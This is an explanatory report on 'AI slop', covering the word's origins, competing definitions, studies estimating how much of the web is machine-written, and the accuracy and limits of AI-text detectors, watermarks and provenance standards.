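# AI slop: is low-quality machine output outgrowing the filters, and what it does to software and creative markets

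## What is slop, and what would it mean for it to outrun the filters?

Slop is low-quality output from generative AI, made in volume with little effort and offered to people who did not ask for it. Examples include pictures of Jesus merged with a shrimp, travel guides that send tourists to the wrong places, and reports of software bugs that do not exist. Generative AI is software that turns a prompt, usually a short written request, into text, images, audio, video or computer code. A language model is the kind that handles text. It learns from very large bodies of writing to predict what comes next, which lets it write emails, essays and working software.

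Bad writing and bad pictures are not new, but Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), the proceedings of a meeting held that March, attributes their recent increase to generative AI, which made them much easier to produce, and to growing opportunities to distribute them. People worry about filters because checking this material still takes somebody's time. A filter is any rule, tool or person that decides which items reach an audience or a reviewer, such as a spam folder or a magazine editor.

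### The word

Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) dates the oldest sense of "slop", soft mud, to the 1700s, and the sense of food waste, as in pig slop, to the 1800s. The second date looks a little late, because Language Log's *Ask LLOG* (2026) quotes a 1747 essay whose author complains of the "nauseous Slop" that distillers and brewers fed to pigs.

Online, "slop" became an insult for lazy, interchangeable entertainment. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, searched archives of the anonymous forum 4chan and found the earliest such use in February 2010. Language Log reports Wiktionary's suggestion that the general slang may have come from an antisemitic term for cheap processed food, coined on 4chan in 2016. The 2010 post is evidence against that, and Language Log favours the obvious source, animal feed.

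The AI sense of "slop" seems to have started as a reaction to the image generators of 2022, according to *First came 'spam'. Now, with AI, we've got 'slop'* (The Star, 2024, reprinted from The New York Times), which found commenters using it on 4chan, YouTube and the programmers' forum Hacker News. It had reached magazines by January 2024, when a Rolling Stone writer used "AI-generated slop" as if readers would know the term, an example collected in O'Toole's *Word* (2024), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. On 6 May 2024, a Twitter user called deepfates predicted that "slop" would become the term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email.

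Two days later, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) took up the idea and limited it in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*. Willison uses language models constantly and likes them, but he objected to people publishing a model's output without reading it first. He argued that not all AI content is slop, just as not all promotional email is spam, and that the word fits material "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". His example was an AI-written Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank as a tourist attraction. He later shortened the test to "unrequested and unreviewed". He also told The New York Times that he had probably come late to the term.

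That June, it was still unclear whether people outside technical circles would pick up the word, but they did. Australia's Macquarie Dictionary made "AI slop" its word of the year in November 2025, and The Economist and Merriam-Webster followed with "slop". More than three hundred members and guests of the American Dialect Society also chose "slop" in a vote on 9 January 2026. Zimmer (2026) noted in *2025 Word of the Year is “slop”* that "AI slop" had been a nominee the year before, and that by 2025 people could drop the "AI" and still be understood.

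The popularity of "slop" has blurred its meaning. Making Science Public's *From sloppers to slopocalypse* (2026), a linguist's collection of words derived from it, records people using "slop" for anything AI makes, good or bad. Other people apply it to things made without AI, such as formulaic fantasy novels and lookalike cars.

### What makes something slop

In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) doubt that any definition will cleanly separate slop from everything else. They instead offer three properties that typical cases tend to share, though a given case may not have all three.

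The first is superficial competence. The item looks skillfully made but has little substance or craft, and it shows no sign that anyone meant to communicate anything. An AI-written office memo has good grammar whether or not it has a point, and the shrimp Jesus is photorealistic.

Asymmetric effort means that the item took far less work than a person without AI would have needed. An everyday example is a colleague who forwards raw output from Gemini, Google's model. A Bluesky user complained of this in a post that Willison reproduced in March 2026, and defined slop as whatever takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce. This definition compares the effort of making a thing with the effort of reading it, whereas Kommers and colleagues compare making it with AI to making it without. The Bluesky user's comparison matters more to anyone who has to judge submissions, because a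 memo that took little effort to write is not much of a problem if it also takes little effort to check.

Mass producibility means being easy to make in bulk for a large audience. ADM+S Centre's *Behind “AI slop”* (2026), based on fieldwork among makers of AI video in China, reports that a typical creator could produce more than 50 videos a week, and that some said they earned between 2,700 and 7,000 Australian dollars a month. One successful genre combined pets, dancing and motorcycles.

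Kommers and colleagues do not think all slop is bad. People's tastes are narrow and varied, and most of what someone would happily watch has too small an audience to pay a human to make it. AI removes that cost, so the niche gets filled. They also point to the critic Clement Greenberg, who in 1939 dismissed Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's paintings as kitsch. The songs are now the Great American Songbook, and Rockwell has a museum. Critics whom Li and Banks cite reply that this argument covers only what individual viewers enjoy and leaves out harm to others, such as damage to creative communities. The kitsch comparison is a fair point about taste, but it doesn't address the burden on a volunteer who has to read forty bug reports to find the two real ones.

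In a later paper, *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop*, two members of the same team, So and Long (2026), propose that slop is best understood as a condition rather than a kind of object. It sets in when AI content is so plentiful and superficially competent that the signs people used to judge quality by stop working. A fluent, well-laid-out letter used to be evidence that the writer had some training or had taken some trouble. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning one that weak producers find hard to fake. When anyone can produce fluent text without effort, fluency no longer distinguishes careful writers from careless ones, which also hurts the careful writers.

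On this view, a tool that removes AI content as pollution has the wrong target, because an item's worth depends on who made it, who uses it and why. So and Long offer this as a hypothesis and present no new data. They propose a research programme that includes studying how people use LinkedIn's button for marking a post as AI slop, and they specify how each of their predictions could fail. Better models should reduce slop if it is a kind of object, because each item improves, but they could make it worse if slop is a condition, because it becomes harder to see past the surface.

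Ordinary users mostly talk about the content itself when they discuss slop. Li and Banks gathered 516 Reddit posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop", written in six forums between January 2023 and October 2025, and sorted the ideas in them by hand. A single post could count under several headings. Faults in the content came up most often, 305 times, including 108 mentions of visual damage such as melted objects and merged bodies, 92 of cruelty and other moral offences, and 63 of senseless plots. Another 110 entries concerned the platforms, which users accused of pushing the material at them. Only 35 objected to the use of AI itself; one commenter, for example, approved of an image's message but wanted a human artist to redraw it. Another 68 expressed enjoyment.

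Li and Banks conclude that slop is AI-generated content that has built-in defects, spreads with help from platforms, and divides audiences. They drew the definition from images and video, so it fits code or prose less well. The sample is also skewed, because people who post in a forum named after Facebook's AI slop have already made up their minds about it. Li and Banks accept that better generators may remove defects such as melted hands.

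### Made by AI, bad, and unwanted

Much of the disagreement about slop comes from confusing whether AI made something, whether it is good, and whether anyone wanted it. MINT Research's *AI Slop*, a literature review, notes that Willison defines slop by the act of pushing unreviewed material on strangers, while Merriam-Webster defines it by low quality, quantity and the use of AI, and doesn't mention whether anyone asked for it.

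The use of AI is a matter of degree. AI-generated material comes entirely from a model, while AI-assisted material is made by a person who uses a model to edit or extend it. Much current writing and most new code at the leading AI companies is AI-generated or AI-assisted to some degree, but most of it is not slop.

Quality is harder to pin down, but the task isn't hopeless. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues interviewed specialists in language technology, writing and philosophy, used the interviews to draw up a list of faults, and had annotators mark passages. The annotators' yes-or-no verdicts on slop were somewhat subjective, but they correlated with qualities of the text such as coherence and relevance. People who call something slop are therefore responding to more than a suspicion about where it came from.

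Whether people want something is also separate from its quality. Li and Banks describe an AI video about a betrayed ginger cat that has 186.5 million views. Merriam-Webster's editors described the general situation this way: "People found it annoying, and people ate it up." Conversely, a sound, carefully tested change to a program can be unwelcome if the people who run the project never asked for it and have no time to read it.

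The word "slop" is useful only when all three conditions hold. But software can directly estimate only one of them, origin, which matters least to the reader.

### Three races

"Outrunning the filters" could mean at least three things, and supply could win one race while losing another.

A detector is software that estimates whether AI made an item. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-made items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human-made items it wrongly flags. AI output outruns detectors if each new generation of models forces them to miss more AI-made items or wrongly flag more human-made ones. This is the outcome So and Long expect, arguing that the statistical traces detectors look for fade as models improve. Even an accurate detector could not identify slop on its own, because an AI-made item may be excellent.

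The review race is between the number of submissions and review capacity, meaning the hours that qualified people have for judging them. It is easiest to see in software, because open-source projects work in public. Each project keeps its code and the history of every change in a repository, and anyone may propose a change by sending a pull request. A maintainer, a person with the right to accept changes, reads it and either closes it or merges it into the project. Submissions outrun review when they need more hours than the maintainers have. Queues lengthen, good proposals wait behind bad ones, and some projects stop taking outside contributions. Even perfect detection would not prevent this, because a maintainer who knows that a model wrote a pull request still has to find out whether it works, unless the project refuses AI code altogether. Magazine editors and people who read security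 reports face the same problem.

The exposure race concerns what people read, hear, watch or buy. Suppose AI songs make up a fifth of the uploads to a music service but a hundredth of the listening. The ratio of their share of listening to their share of uploads is then one-twentieth, which means the filters greatly reduce exposure even if the catalogue is cluttered. A ratio near one would mean that the filters do nothing. A ratio above one would mean that something is promoting the material, which is plausible where the filter is a recommendation algorithm. TikTok pays creators largely by how widely their videos spread, and some of the Reddit users in Li and Banks's sample had pressed "not interested" hundreds of times and still found slop in their feeds.

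Where money goes depends more on what people see than on how much is produced. Skilled people can lose money through displacement or dilution. Displacement is a fall in their sales, pay or jobs because AI output replaces their work. Dilution is a fall in each producer's share of a fixed pool of money or attention because more items compete for it.

Detecting, filtering and curating are also different tasks. Detecting means estimating where an item came from. Filtering means deciding whether it gets through, and it can work without detection. For example, a cap on uploads per account slows both human and machine spammers. Curating means picking out what deserves attention from what gets through, which takes judgement about quality and is the hardest of the three to automate.

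AI's share of supply can be measured among newly published items (the new-content share) or among everything now available, old and new (the total share). If an archive of 1,000 human-made articles grows by 100 a year, and AI writes half of the new ones, the new-content share is 50 per cent every year. The total share is about 4.5 per cent after one year (50 of 1,100 articles) and 25 per cent after ten (500 of 2,000), and it keeps rising towards 50 per cent.

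## How much of the web is machine-written, and is the share still rising?

AI wrote or edited the text on roughly a quarter of public webpages in August 2026, according to the largest study so far, and that share is still rising. The share of new content is harder to estimate. Among new English-language articles it has stayed near half since early 2025, but articles are only one kind of page.

These figures measure AI text, and an unknown share of that text is slop, so they can at most put an upper limit on the amount of slop.

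### The measurements

Most of the evidence comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies a large sample of the public web about once a month and gives the copies away. Its crawler cannot log in, so the archive leaves out most social media.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, took 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 of these monthly snapshots, dated January 2019 to August 2026. They ran every page through Open Pangram, Pangram's free detector, and the English pages through a second detector, Binoculars. They corrected for both detectors' mistakes. They estimate that 23.6 per cent of pages were AI-generated in August 2026 (95 per cent interval 22.9 to 24.4). The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

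*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same archive and the same free detector but found a much lower share. In a random sample of 10,000 English pages from July 2026, 10 per cent showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35 per cent. However, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, and Pew warns that they are not a random subset. The 35 per cent figure also averages over nearly four years, including 2023, when AI text was much rarer, so the share for pages published in 2026 is probably higher.

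In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled pages from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. For each of 33 months from August 2022 to May 2025, they aimed for 10,000 newly archived addresses, allowed one page per site, and ran the longest paragraph of each English page through Pangram's commercial AI detector. By mid-2025, the detector classed about 35 per cent of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from zero before ChatGPT's release.

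The highest figure comes from the marketing agency Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) averaged the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles published between January 2020 and March 2026. AI wrote most of the text in 36 per cent of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48 per cent after two years. The share was 49.6 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

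A fifth study, *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), counts whole websites. It examines 15 pages from each site and calls the site AI-dominant only if the pages taken together look machine-written. This strict test wrongly labelled about one in 800 human-written sites. Among sites that Common Crawl first archived in the second half of 2022, 2.0 per cent were AI-dominant. The figure was 25.0 per cent for the first half of 2025 and 20.9 per cent for the first half of 2026. The dip may not be real, because the study's free detector missed every test site the researchers built with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and some other recent models.

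### Why the counts disagree

Graphite and Dolezal et al. both measured the share of new content, which should be higher than the total share because pages written before 2022 lower the total. Graphite sampled only articles and lists whose code labels them as articles. Publishers add that label largely to help search engines, so the sample probably leans towards sites that chase search traffic, which are the most tempted to use cheap AI writing. Dolezal et al. counted one page per site, which gives a new hobby blog as much weight as a newspaper.

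Visokay and colleagues, Bestvater and colleagues, and Dolezal and colleagues all include pages that a person wrote and AI then revised, whereas Graphite counts an article only if AI contributed to most of it. Graphite's rule probably makes little difference to its result, since one of its detectors found AI-assisted passages in 1.9 per cent of the articles and another labelled 6.4 per cent as mixed.

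Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8 per cent of English-only pages contain AI text, against 17.0 per cent of pages with no English. The second estimate is less certain, because Open Pangram caught only 36 per cent of AI text in other languages in tests, and the test material came from models of around 2023. When the team varied its assumptions, the figure for pages with no English ranged from 13.3 to 18.4 per cent, while the English-only figure barely changed.

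### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

The pages that a detector flags come from two groups: AI pages that it catches and human pages that it flags by mistake. The flagged share is therefore the true share times the sensitivity, plus the remaining share times the false-positive rate. Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

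Bestvater and colleagues did not apply this correction to their flagged share of 10 per cent. The detector had also flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT existed, which is a fair estimate of its false-positive rate. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught 72 per cent of fully AI-generated English text in a public benchmark. The corrected share is then (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01), or about 13 per cent. The correction raises the figure because the AI pages the detector misses outnumber the human pages it wrongly flags.

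This still leaves a large gap between 13 per cent and the 32.8 per cent that Visokay and colleagues report for English-only pages. The correction alone would close it only if the detector had caught just 28 per cent of the AI pages in Pew's sample. The choice of pages is a likelier cause. Visokay and colleagues strip out menus and other repeated material, then discard any page with fewer than 500 characters left, which removes about 42 per cent of pages. AI text is twice as common on long pages as on short ones, so discarding the shortest raises the AI share.

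Visokay and colleagues calculate that without this step their detector would flag roughly 13 to 19 per cent of English pages. Pew's 10 per cent is below that range, although they write that the range brackets it. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from how each team set up the detector. With Pew's settings it flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, and with Visokay and colleagues' settings it flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from before 2022. A stricter setting gives fewer false alarms but misses more AI text.

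False-positive rates can also vary widely within one study. On pages that mix English with another language, Open Pangram flagged 28.5 per cent of those from before 2022, when almost nothing on the web came from a language model. If it flagged 30 per cent of such pages today, the formula would put the true machine-written share at only about 3 per cent. Visokay and colleagues therefore measured the rate separately by language, length, type of site and how well other sites link to it. To check that Open Pangram's flags on old pages were mistakes, they ran 20,100 of those pages through Pangram's newest commercial detector, which flagged only two.

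The second detector, Binoculars, helped less than the researchers had hoped. It caught 73 per cent of AI text in the same benchmark, but it flags only 8 to 13 per cent of the recent webpages that Open Pangram flags. The web estimate therefore depends mostly on Open Pangram.

### A flat new-content share and a rising total

Axios, in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, took Graphite's plateau as a sign that the feared takeover of online writing had not happened, at least so far. That is a fair reading for new articles, but the machine-written share of all articles can keep rising, as in the archive of 1,000 articles described earlier. Old web pages also disappear, which speeds up the change.

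Let s be the total share, f the new-content share, and r the yearly turnover, meaning the fraction of each year's pages that were not there the year before. If the pages that vanish are typical of the old ones, next year's total share is (1 − r)s + rf, a change of r(f − s). If r is 0.2, f is 0.5 and s is 0.1, the total share rises by 8 points in the first year, to 18 per cent. If r and f stay constant, the next two years add 6.4 and 5.1 points, and the rise keeps slowing as s approaches 50 per cent. The turnover of 0.2 is only an illustration, because none of these studies measured it.

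The 8 points match the current pace that Visokay and colleagues estimate. But they found growth speeding up, whereas under the formula it should slow once f is flat. Some acceleration is expected, since f was still climbing from almost nothing in 2023 and reached its plateau only around the start of 2025, but this does not explain all of it. The share of English-only pages with AI text rose from about 16 per cent in January 2025 to 32.8 per cent in August 2026, or 10.8 points a year. With f at 0.5, that pace requires a yearly turnover of about 42 per cent. In the previous two years, when f averaged roughly 35 per cent, a turnover of about 26 per cent would have been enough to produce the growth in that period.

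One possible explanation is that turnover really rose, because AI makes it easy to publish more. He and Govindan examined established sites that had become AI-dominant and compared their output before and after ChatGPT's release. The typical AI-dominant site had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages afterwards, while the typical human-written site had 0.7 times as many.

The share f may also have kept rising outside Graphite's sample, on shop pages, company pages and pages in several languages. Among pages that mix English with another language, the machine-written share rose 2.7 points a year up to January 2025 and 9.2 points a year since. Graphite may also have underestimated recent growth within its sample. Its detectors missed fewer than 2 per cent of the articles the researchers generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but the researchers did not test human-edited drafts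 or articles from other models. Site owners may also be rewriting old pages with AI, which raises s even if no pages are replaced.

The detector may have changed how it behaves on modern human writing, so a rise in the flagged share could reflect more AI text or more false alarms, and the data cannot fully separate the two. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the detector's error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Under that assumption, their August 2026 estimate stayed between 22.3 and 24.2 per cent across 15 versions of their model. In a smaller pilot that let the false-positive rate drift from month to month, the estimate ranged from 9 to 22 per cent, and the estimated share declined towards the end.

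Evidence from outside the model mostly suggests that the rise is real. Among .com pages in Pew's samples, the flagged share grew by about one point every half-year from early 2024 to late 2025, then jumped by 2.7 points, to 9.4 per cent, in the first half of 2026. Pew used the same free detector, so a drift in its errors could affect both studies. Pew also counted punctuation, which does not depend on a detector. AI models use em dashes far more than people do, and pages dated after ChatGPT's release had 4.6 em dashes per 10,000 words in the second half of 2024 and 11.2 in the first half of 2026, though some people may have picked up AI punctuation habits. But words that models are known to overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry", are about as common now as in early 2024, possibly because newer models have dropped them.

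So the total share is very likely still rising, but the near-doubling of its growth rate is less certain.

### How much of it people meet

To estimate exposure rather than just count pages, Visokay and colleagues sort sites by PageRank, a score that Google's founders invented. A site scores highly if many other high-scoring sites link to it, and the score can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend there.

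AI text is most common on sites with the fewest links pointing to them. In August 2026 it appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages in the most central group, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5 per cent in the least central. The outer groups include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. The two outermost groups hold 70.5 per cent of pages and account for 78.8 per cent of the growth since late 2021. Adjusting for language, length and type of site barely changes the pattern. AI text is also less common on government and university sites, at about 6 per cent each, than on .com sites, at 29.5 per cent.

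AI text's position at the edge of the web only modestly reduces how much of it a reader who clicks links at random would see. Such a reader would spend about 30 per cent of their time in the central group, which holds only 2.7 per cent of pages. Weighting each group by time spent there, AI text would make up between 16 and 21 per cent of what they see, compared with 23.6 per cent of all pages. Real people don't click at random, and many arrive through a search engine, so their exposure may differ.

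Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. A detector classified 14 per cent of the English articles as mostly AI-made, and 7 per cent of those in first place. In an earlier test, the detector wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of human-written articles. If it had the same error rate on the search results, correcting for this would lower the two figures to about 10 and 3 per cent.

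Graphite compares its result with the AI-made share of new articles, roughly 50 per cent, which overstates Google's filtering because search results also include many old articles. The AI-made share of all pages is a better comparison. On Visokay and colleagues' figures, that was around 20 per cent for English-only pages in mid-2025, so by this rough comparison Google cut exposure by about half. Graphite suspects that AI articles stopped gaining ground because publishers learned that they do badly in search. That would fit the timing, but Graphite did not test it. AI-made articles made up 18 per cent of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited, a slightly higher share than in Google's results.

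Bing seems to filter out fewer machine-written sites than Google, though the studies of the two search engines used different questions and detectors, so they can't establish this. The researchers He and Govindan searched Bing between February and August 2025 for 10,000 titles from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides. For 43.8 per cent of the searches, at least one of the top ten results led to an AI-dominant site. That figure is a minimum, because the researchers could classify only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites that came up, and their detector misses text from newer models. Bing ranked AI-dominant sites only slightly lower than the others, with a median rank of 12 against 11.

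### Is the text any worse?

Some AI sites closely fit the description of slop. He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared one advertising account and together held more than 290,000 posts. Each covered a single narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. A car-parts company's maintenance guides all still began with a scrap of code that language models often put before their output. The web address of a former nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, now hosts generic posts on topics from the weather to tattoos. But the researchers also found AI-dominant sites belonging to plumbers, heating contractors and health clinics, which may well meet their customers' needs.

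About 80 per cent of AI-dominant sites had a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or something to sell, compared with 60 per cent of other sites. About 3.1 per cent asked readers to subscribe or donate, compared with 8.6 per cent of the others, which suggests that AI-dominant sites rely on one-off visitors rather than a returning audience.

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common fears about AI text on the web by checking whether a measure of each tracked the amount of AI text from month to month. Two of the fears held up. In months with more AI text, pages were closer to each other in meaning, and AI pages were on average 33 per cent more alike than other pages. The writing also became more cheerful, with AI pages scoring about twice as high for positive sentiment. Pages did not become measurably more alike in style, more padded or poorer in links to other sites, and they did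 not contain more false claims. In a survey of Americans, though, 75 per cent agreed that they were meeting false information more often as AI content spread.

The finding on accuracy is weaker than it looks. Fifty fact-checkers judged claims from five articles each, so they covered at most 250 articles across 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate rise in errors. The month-by-month method also weakens both this finding and the positive ones, because anything else that changed steadily after 2022 would show the same correlation. That makes the direct comparisons between AI pages and other pages more persuasive.

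*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pangram's commercial detector flagged 9.1 per cent of 186,507 articles published by 1,528 American newspapers between June and September 2025. It classed 5.2 per cent as fully AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as a mixture. The total is far below the 35 per cent that Dolezal and colleagues found for new websites a few months earlier, probably because newspapers have editors and reputations to protect. The detector flagged 1.7 per cent of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. It flagged 31 per cent of articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish.

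In this sample the AI articles were clearly less accurate. About 41 per cent of those the detector labelled fully AI-generated contained hallucinations (false statements made up by a model), 8.2 times the rate in articles labelled human. Part of that gap could come from thin editing at the small papers that use AI most. But comparing articles directly gives better evidence on accuracy than a trend across months, so Dolezal and colleagues' result is not very reassuring. Readers also had little chance to judge for themselves, because only seven of the 200 flagged articles that Russell and colleagues checked by hand disclosed the use of AI.

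## How reliably can AI output be recognised?

The best detectors catch about 97 per cent of texts written entirely by a model and wrongly flag almost no English text by human writers. They do worse on texts that a person and a model wrote together, texts in other languages, and texts that someone has reworded. Some methods detect traces in the item itself and work without help from the company behind the model, while others detect a mark that the company added on purpose.

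### Traces in the text

Binoculars, which rarely agreed with Open Pangram on recent webpages, measures how predictable a text is. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues described it in *Spotting LLMs with Binoculars* (2024). A language model reads the text and, before each word, estimates how likely every possible next word is. If the model rated most of the actual words as likely, the text has low perplexity, the usual measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Models write by picking likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity.

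Perplexity also depends on the subject, though. A story about a capybara who studies astrophysics is surprising whoever writes it. Binoculars corrects for this with a second, closely related model:

score = log(perplexity) / log(cross-perplexity)

Cross-perplexity measures how surprising the second model's predictions would be to the first. Binoculars flags a text when its score is low, which means the text is about as predictable as a machine's version would have been. The method needs nothing from the maker of the model that wrote the text, not even sample output. However, some people write predictably too, and rewording can hide the signal. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) cites a test of DetectGPT, a related detector, in which rewording cut the share of AI text caught from 70.3 to 4.6 per cent, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

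Pangram is a trained classifier, a neural network that learns from many labelled examples of human and AI writing. Its developers also look for human texts that the network wrongly flags, train it on them and repeat, a method they call hard-negative mining. Training requires samples of each model's output, which anyone can generate, but the developers have to keep up with new models. Detection is harder in languages with fewer examples. Pangram's free version caught 36 per cent of the non-English AI text in one test, and its commercial detector caught 71 per cent when Visokay and colleagues ran it on the same text. Classifiers can also work on sound, and the music service Deezer screens uploads with its own detector.

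Madler, of the company Sitefire, studied how a text is organised, which is harder to change than its wording. He collected 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT and had five models write new versions from a summary of each. Another model then answered 176 questions about each post's structure. The AI posts tended to state a thesis and announce their plan at the start, contrast a modern approach with an outdated one, and restate the thesis at the end. A classifier using only these answers scored 97.0 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives human and AI posts equal weight. When the models reworded their own posts, the score fell only to 96.1.

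Despite its high score, the classifier wrongly flagged 20 of the 290 human posts in the test, a false-positive rate of about 7 per cent. It missed 9 of the 1,450 AI posts. The best word-based classifiers made no mistakes on the same posts before the posts were reworded, so structure is more useful as a second check than as a replacement for word-based detection. Madler tested only company blogs, and the AI posts were all written in a single pass.

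### Marks that the maker adds

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model leaves in its output. Google's system, SynthID, covers text, photos, audio and video, according to the United Nations University. Google DeepMind published the text version in 2024, and Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the variant that Anthropic uses for Claude.

When a model writes, several next words are often about equally good, and the model picks one using a random number. A watermarked model instead calculates that number from a secret key and the last few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match it.

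Watermarks fail on short passages because chance can easily produce a similar pattern in a small number of words. As an illustration, suppose a watermark's key gives each candidate word a score of 0 or 1, and the model favours words that score 1. Over 400 free choices, text without the watermark would have about 200 words that score 1, give or take 10, so a text with 240 would almost certainly carry the watermark. Over 25 choices, text without the watermark would have 12 or 13, give or take 2 or 3, so a text with 15, the same 60 per cent, would be very weak evidence of a watermark.

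Watermarks are also weaker in factual text and code, because the model often has only one right choice for the next word. That limits their use against machine-written pull requests, although comments in the code can still carry a watermark. Light editing probably leaves a watermark in place, but a complete rewrite removes it.

To make a watermark useful, a model's maker has to build it in, keep the key secret and let other people check texts against it. Anthropic's key cannot be used to identify another company's model or confirm that a person wrote something. Axios, in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), warned that a press officer who used Claude only to tidy up or translate a release could end up with an AI mark on it. Anthropic says light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words for the mark to register, while a translation does carry the mark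 because Claude chooses every word.

For images and other files, many companies use C2PA, an open standard for recording where a file came from. The software or camera that makes the file attaches a cryptographically signed note of its origin, so that anyone can detect later changes to the note. Checking the note is much less error-prone than guessing from style, but the note is easily lost, and TechInformed, a technology news site, points out that C2PA does not stop people from removing it. Some versions add an invisible watermark or a fingerprint lookup so that software can find a lost note again. A missing note does not show whether AI made a file, because most human-made files never had one.

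### How accurate are the best detectors?

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors, Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero, with an open-source one. They used nearly 2,000 human passages, from news articles to restaurant reviews, and AI passages of the same kinds. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that on medium and long texts Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI or AI writing for human. On short texts its error rates were generally below 1 per cent, though it missed 2 per cent of restaurant reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two commercial detectors wrongly flagged at most 1 per cent of longer texts but struggled with very short ones. A 2025 summary from BFI, the University of Chicago institute that published the paper, said open-source detectors labelled up to 78 per cent of human text as AI.

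In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested newer versions of the three commercial detectors. It took 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, short-story writers and scientists, and had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write new passages in the same three genres. When the models were given only a simple request, each detector missed at most two of the 297 AI passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction.

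The detectors did worse when the models imitated a particular author's style. Pangram missed 10 per cent of these passages, GPTZero 11 per cent and Originality.ai 18 per cent. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific passages. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. If it had counted these verdicts as catches, Pangram's overall miss rate would have been 6 per cent.

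The newest and largest benchmark includes general-purpose models, which nobody trained specifically as detectors. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked them whether a person or an AI had written a text. Ten models judged the full set of 36,427 documents, and all 72 models in the study judged a sample of 860. On the full set, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 per cent of fully AI-generated texts, the same as the detector Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 English texts known to be by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One member of the team works at Pangram, but a finding that general-purpose models match its product hardly helps the company.

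General models have become much better at recognising AI text. GPT-4o, from 2024, classified 55 per cent of the sample's texts correctly, and Claude Fable 5.2 classified 94 per cent. Judging 1,000 documents costs about $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with $376 for Pangram at list prices.

The best detection models get only about 77 to 81 per cent right when a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the prose. Part of the problem is that definitions of AI writing differ. The benchmark counts any human text that passed through a model as AI prose, even if the model changed very little, whereas Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. Because so much writing now mixes human and AI work, this weakness matters more than the 97 per cent figure suggests.

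Some people are also very good at spotting AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked readers to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles were AI-generated. Readers who rarely used language models did little better than guessing. But when five frequent users voted on each article, the majority was wrong about only one of the 300, even though some of the AI articles had been reworded. Using five readers per article is far too expensive for a large website, but it could work for a magazine deciding a few serious cases.

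### Could better models make detection impossible?

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that detection must fail as models come to write like people. The distance d between AI and human writing is the share of AI texts that the best possible detector flags as AI minus the share of human texts that it flags. It is 1 if the two kinds of writing never overlap and 0 if they are identical.

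No detector can beat the best rule, so its sensitivity is at most its false-positive rate plus d. To catch 90 per cent of AI text while flagging 1 per cent of human text, d must be at least 0.89. The paper expresses the limit as the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one:

chance of ranking the pair correctly ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

If d is 0.2, the limit is 68 per cent, and if d is 0, it is 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss.

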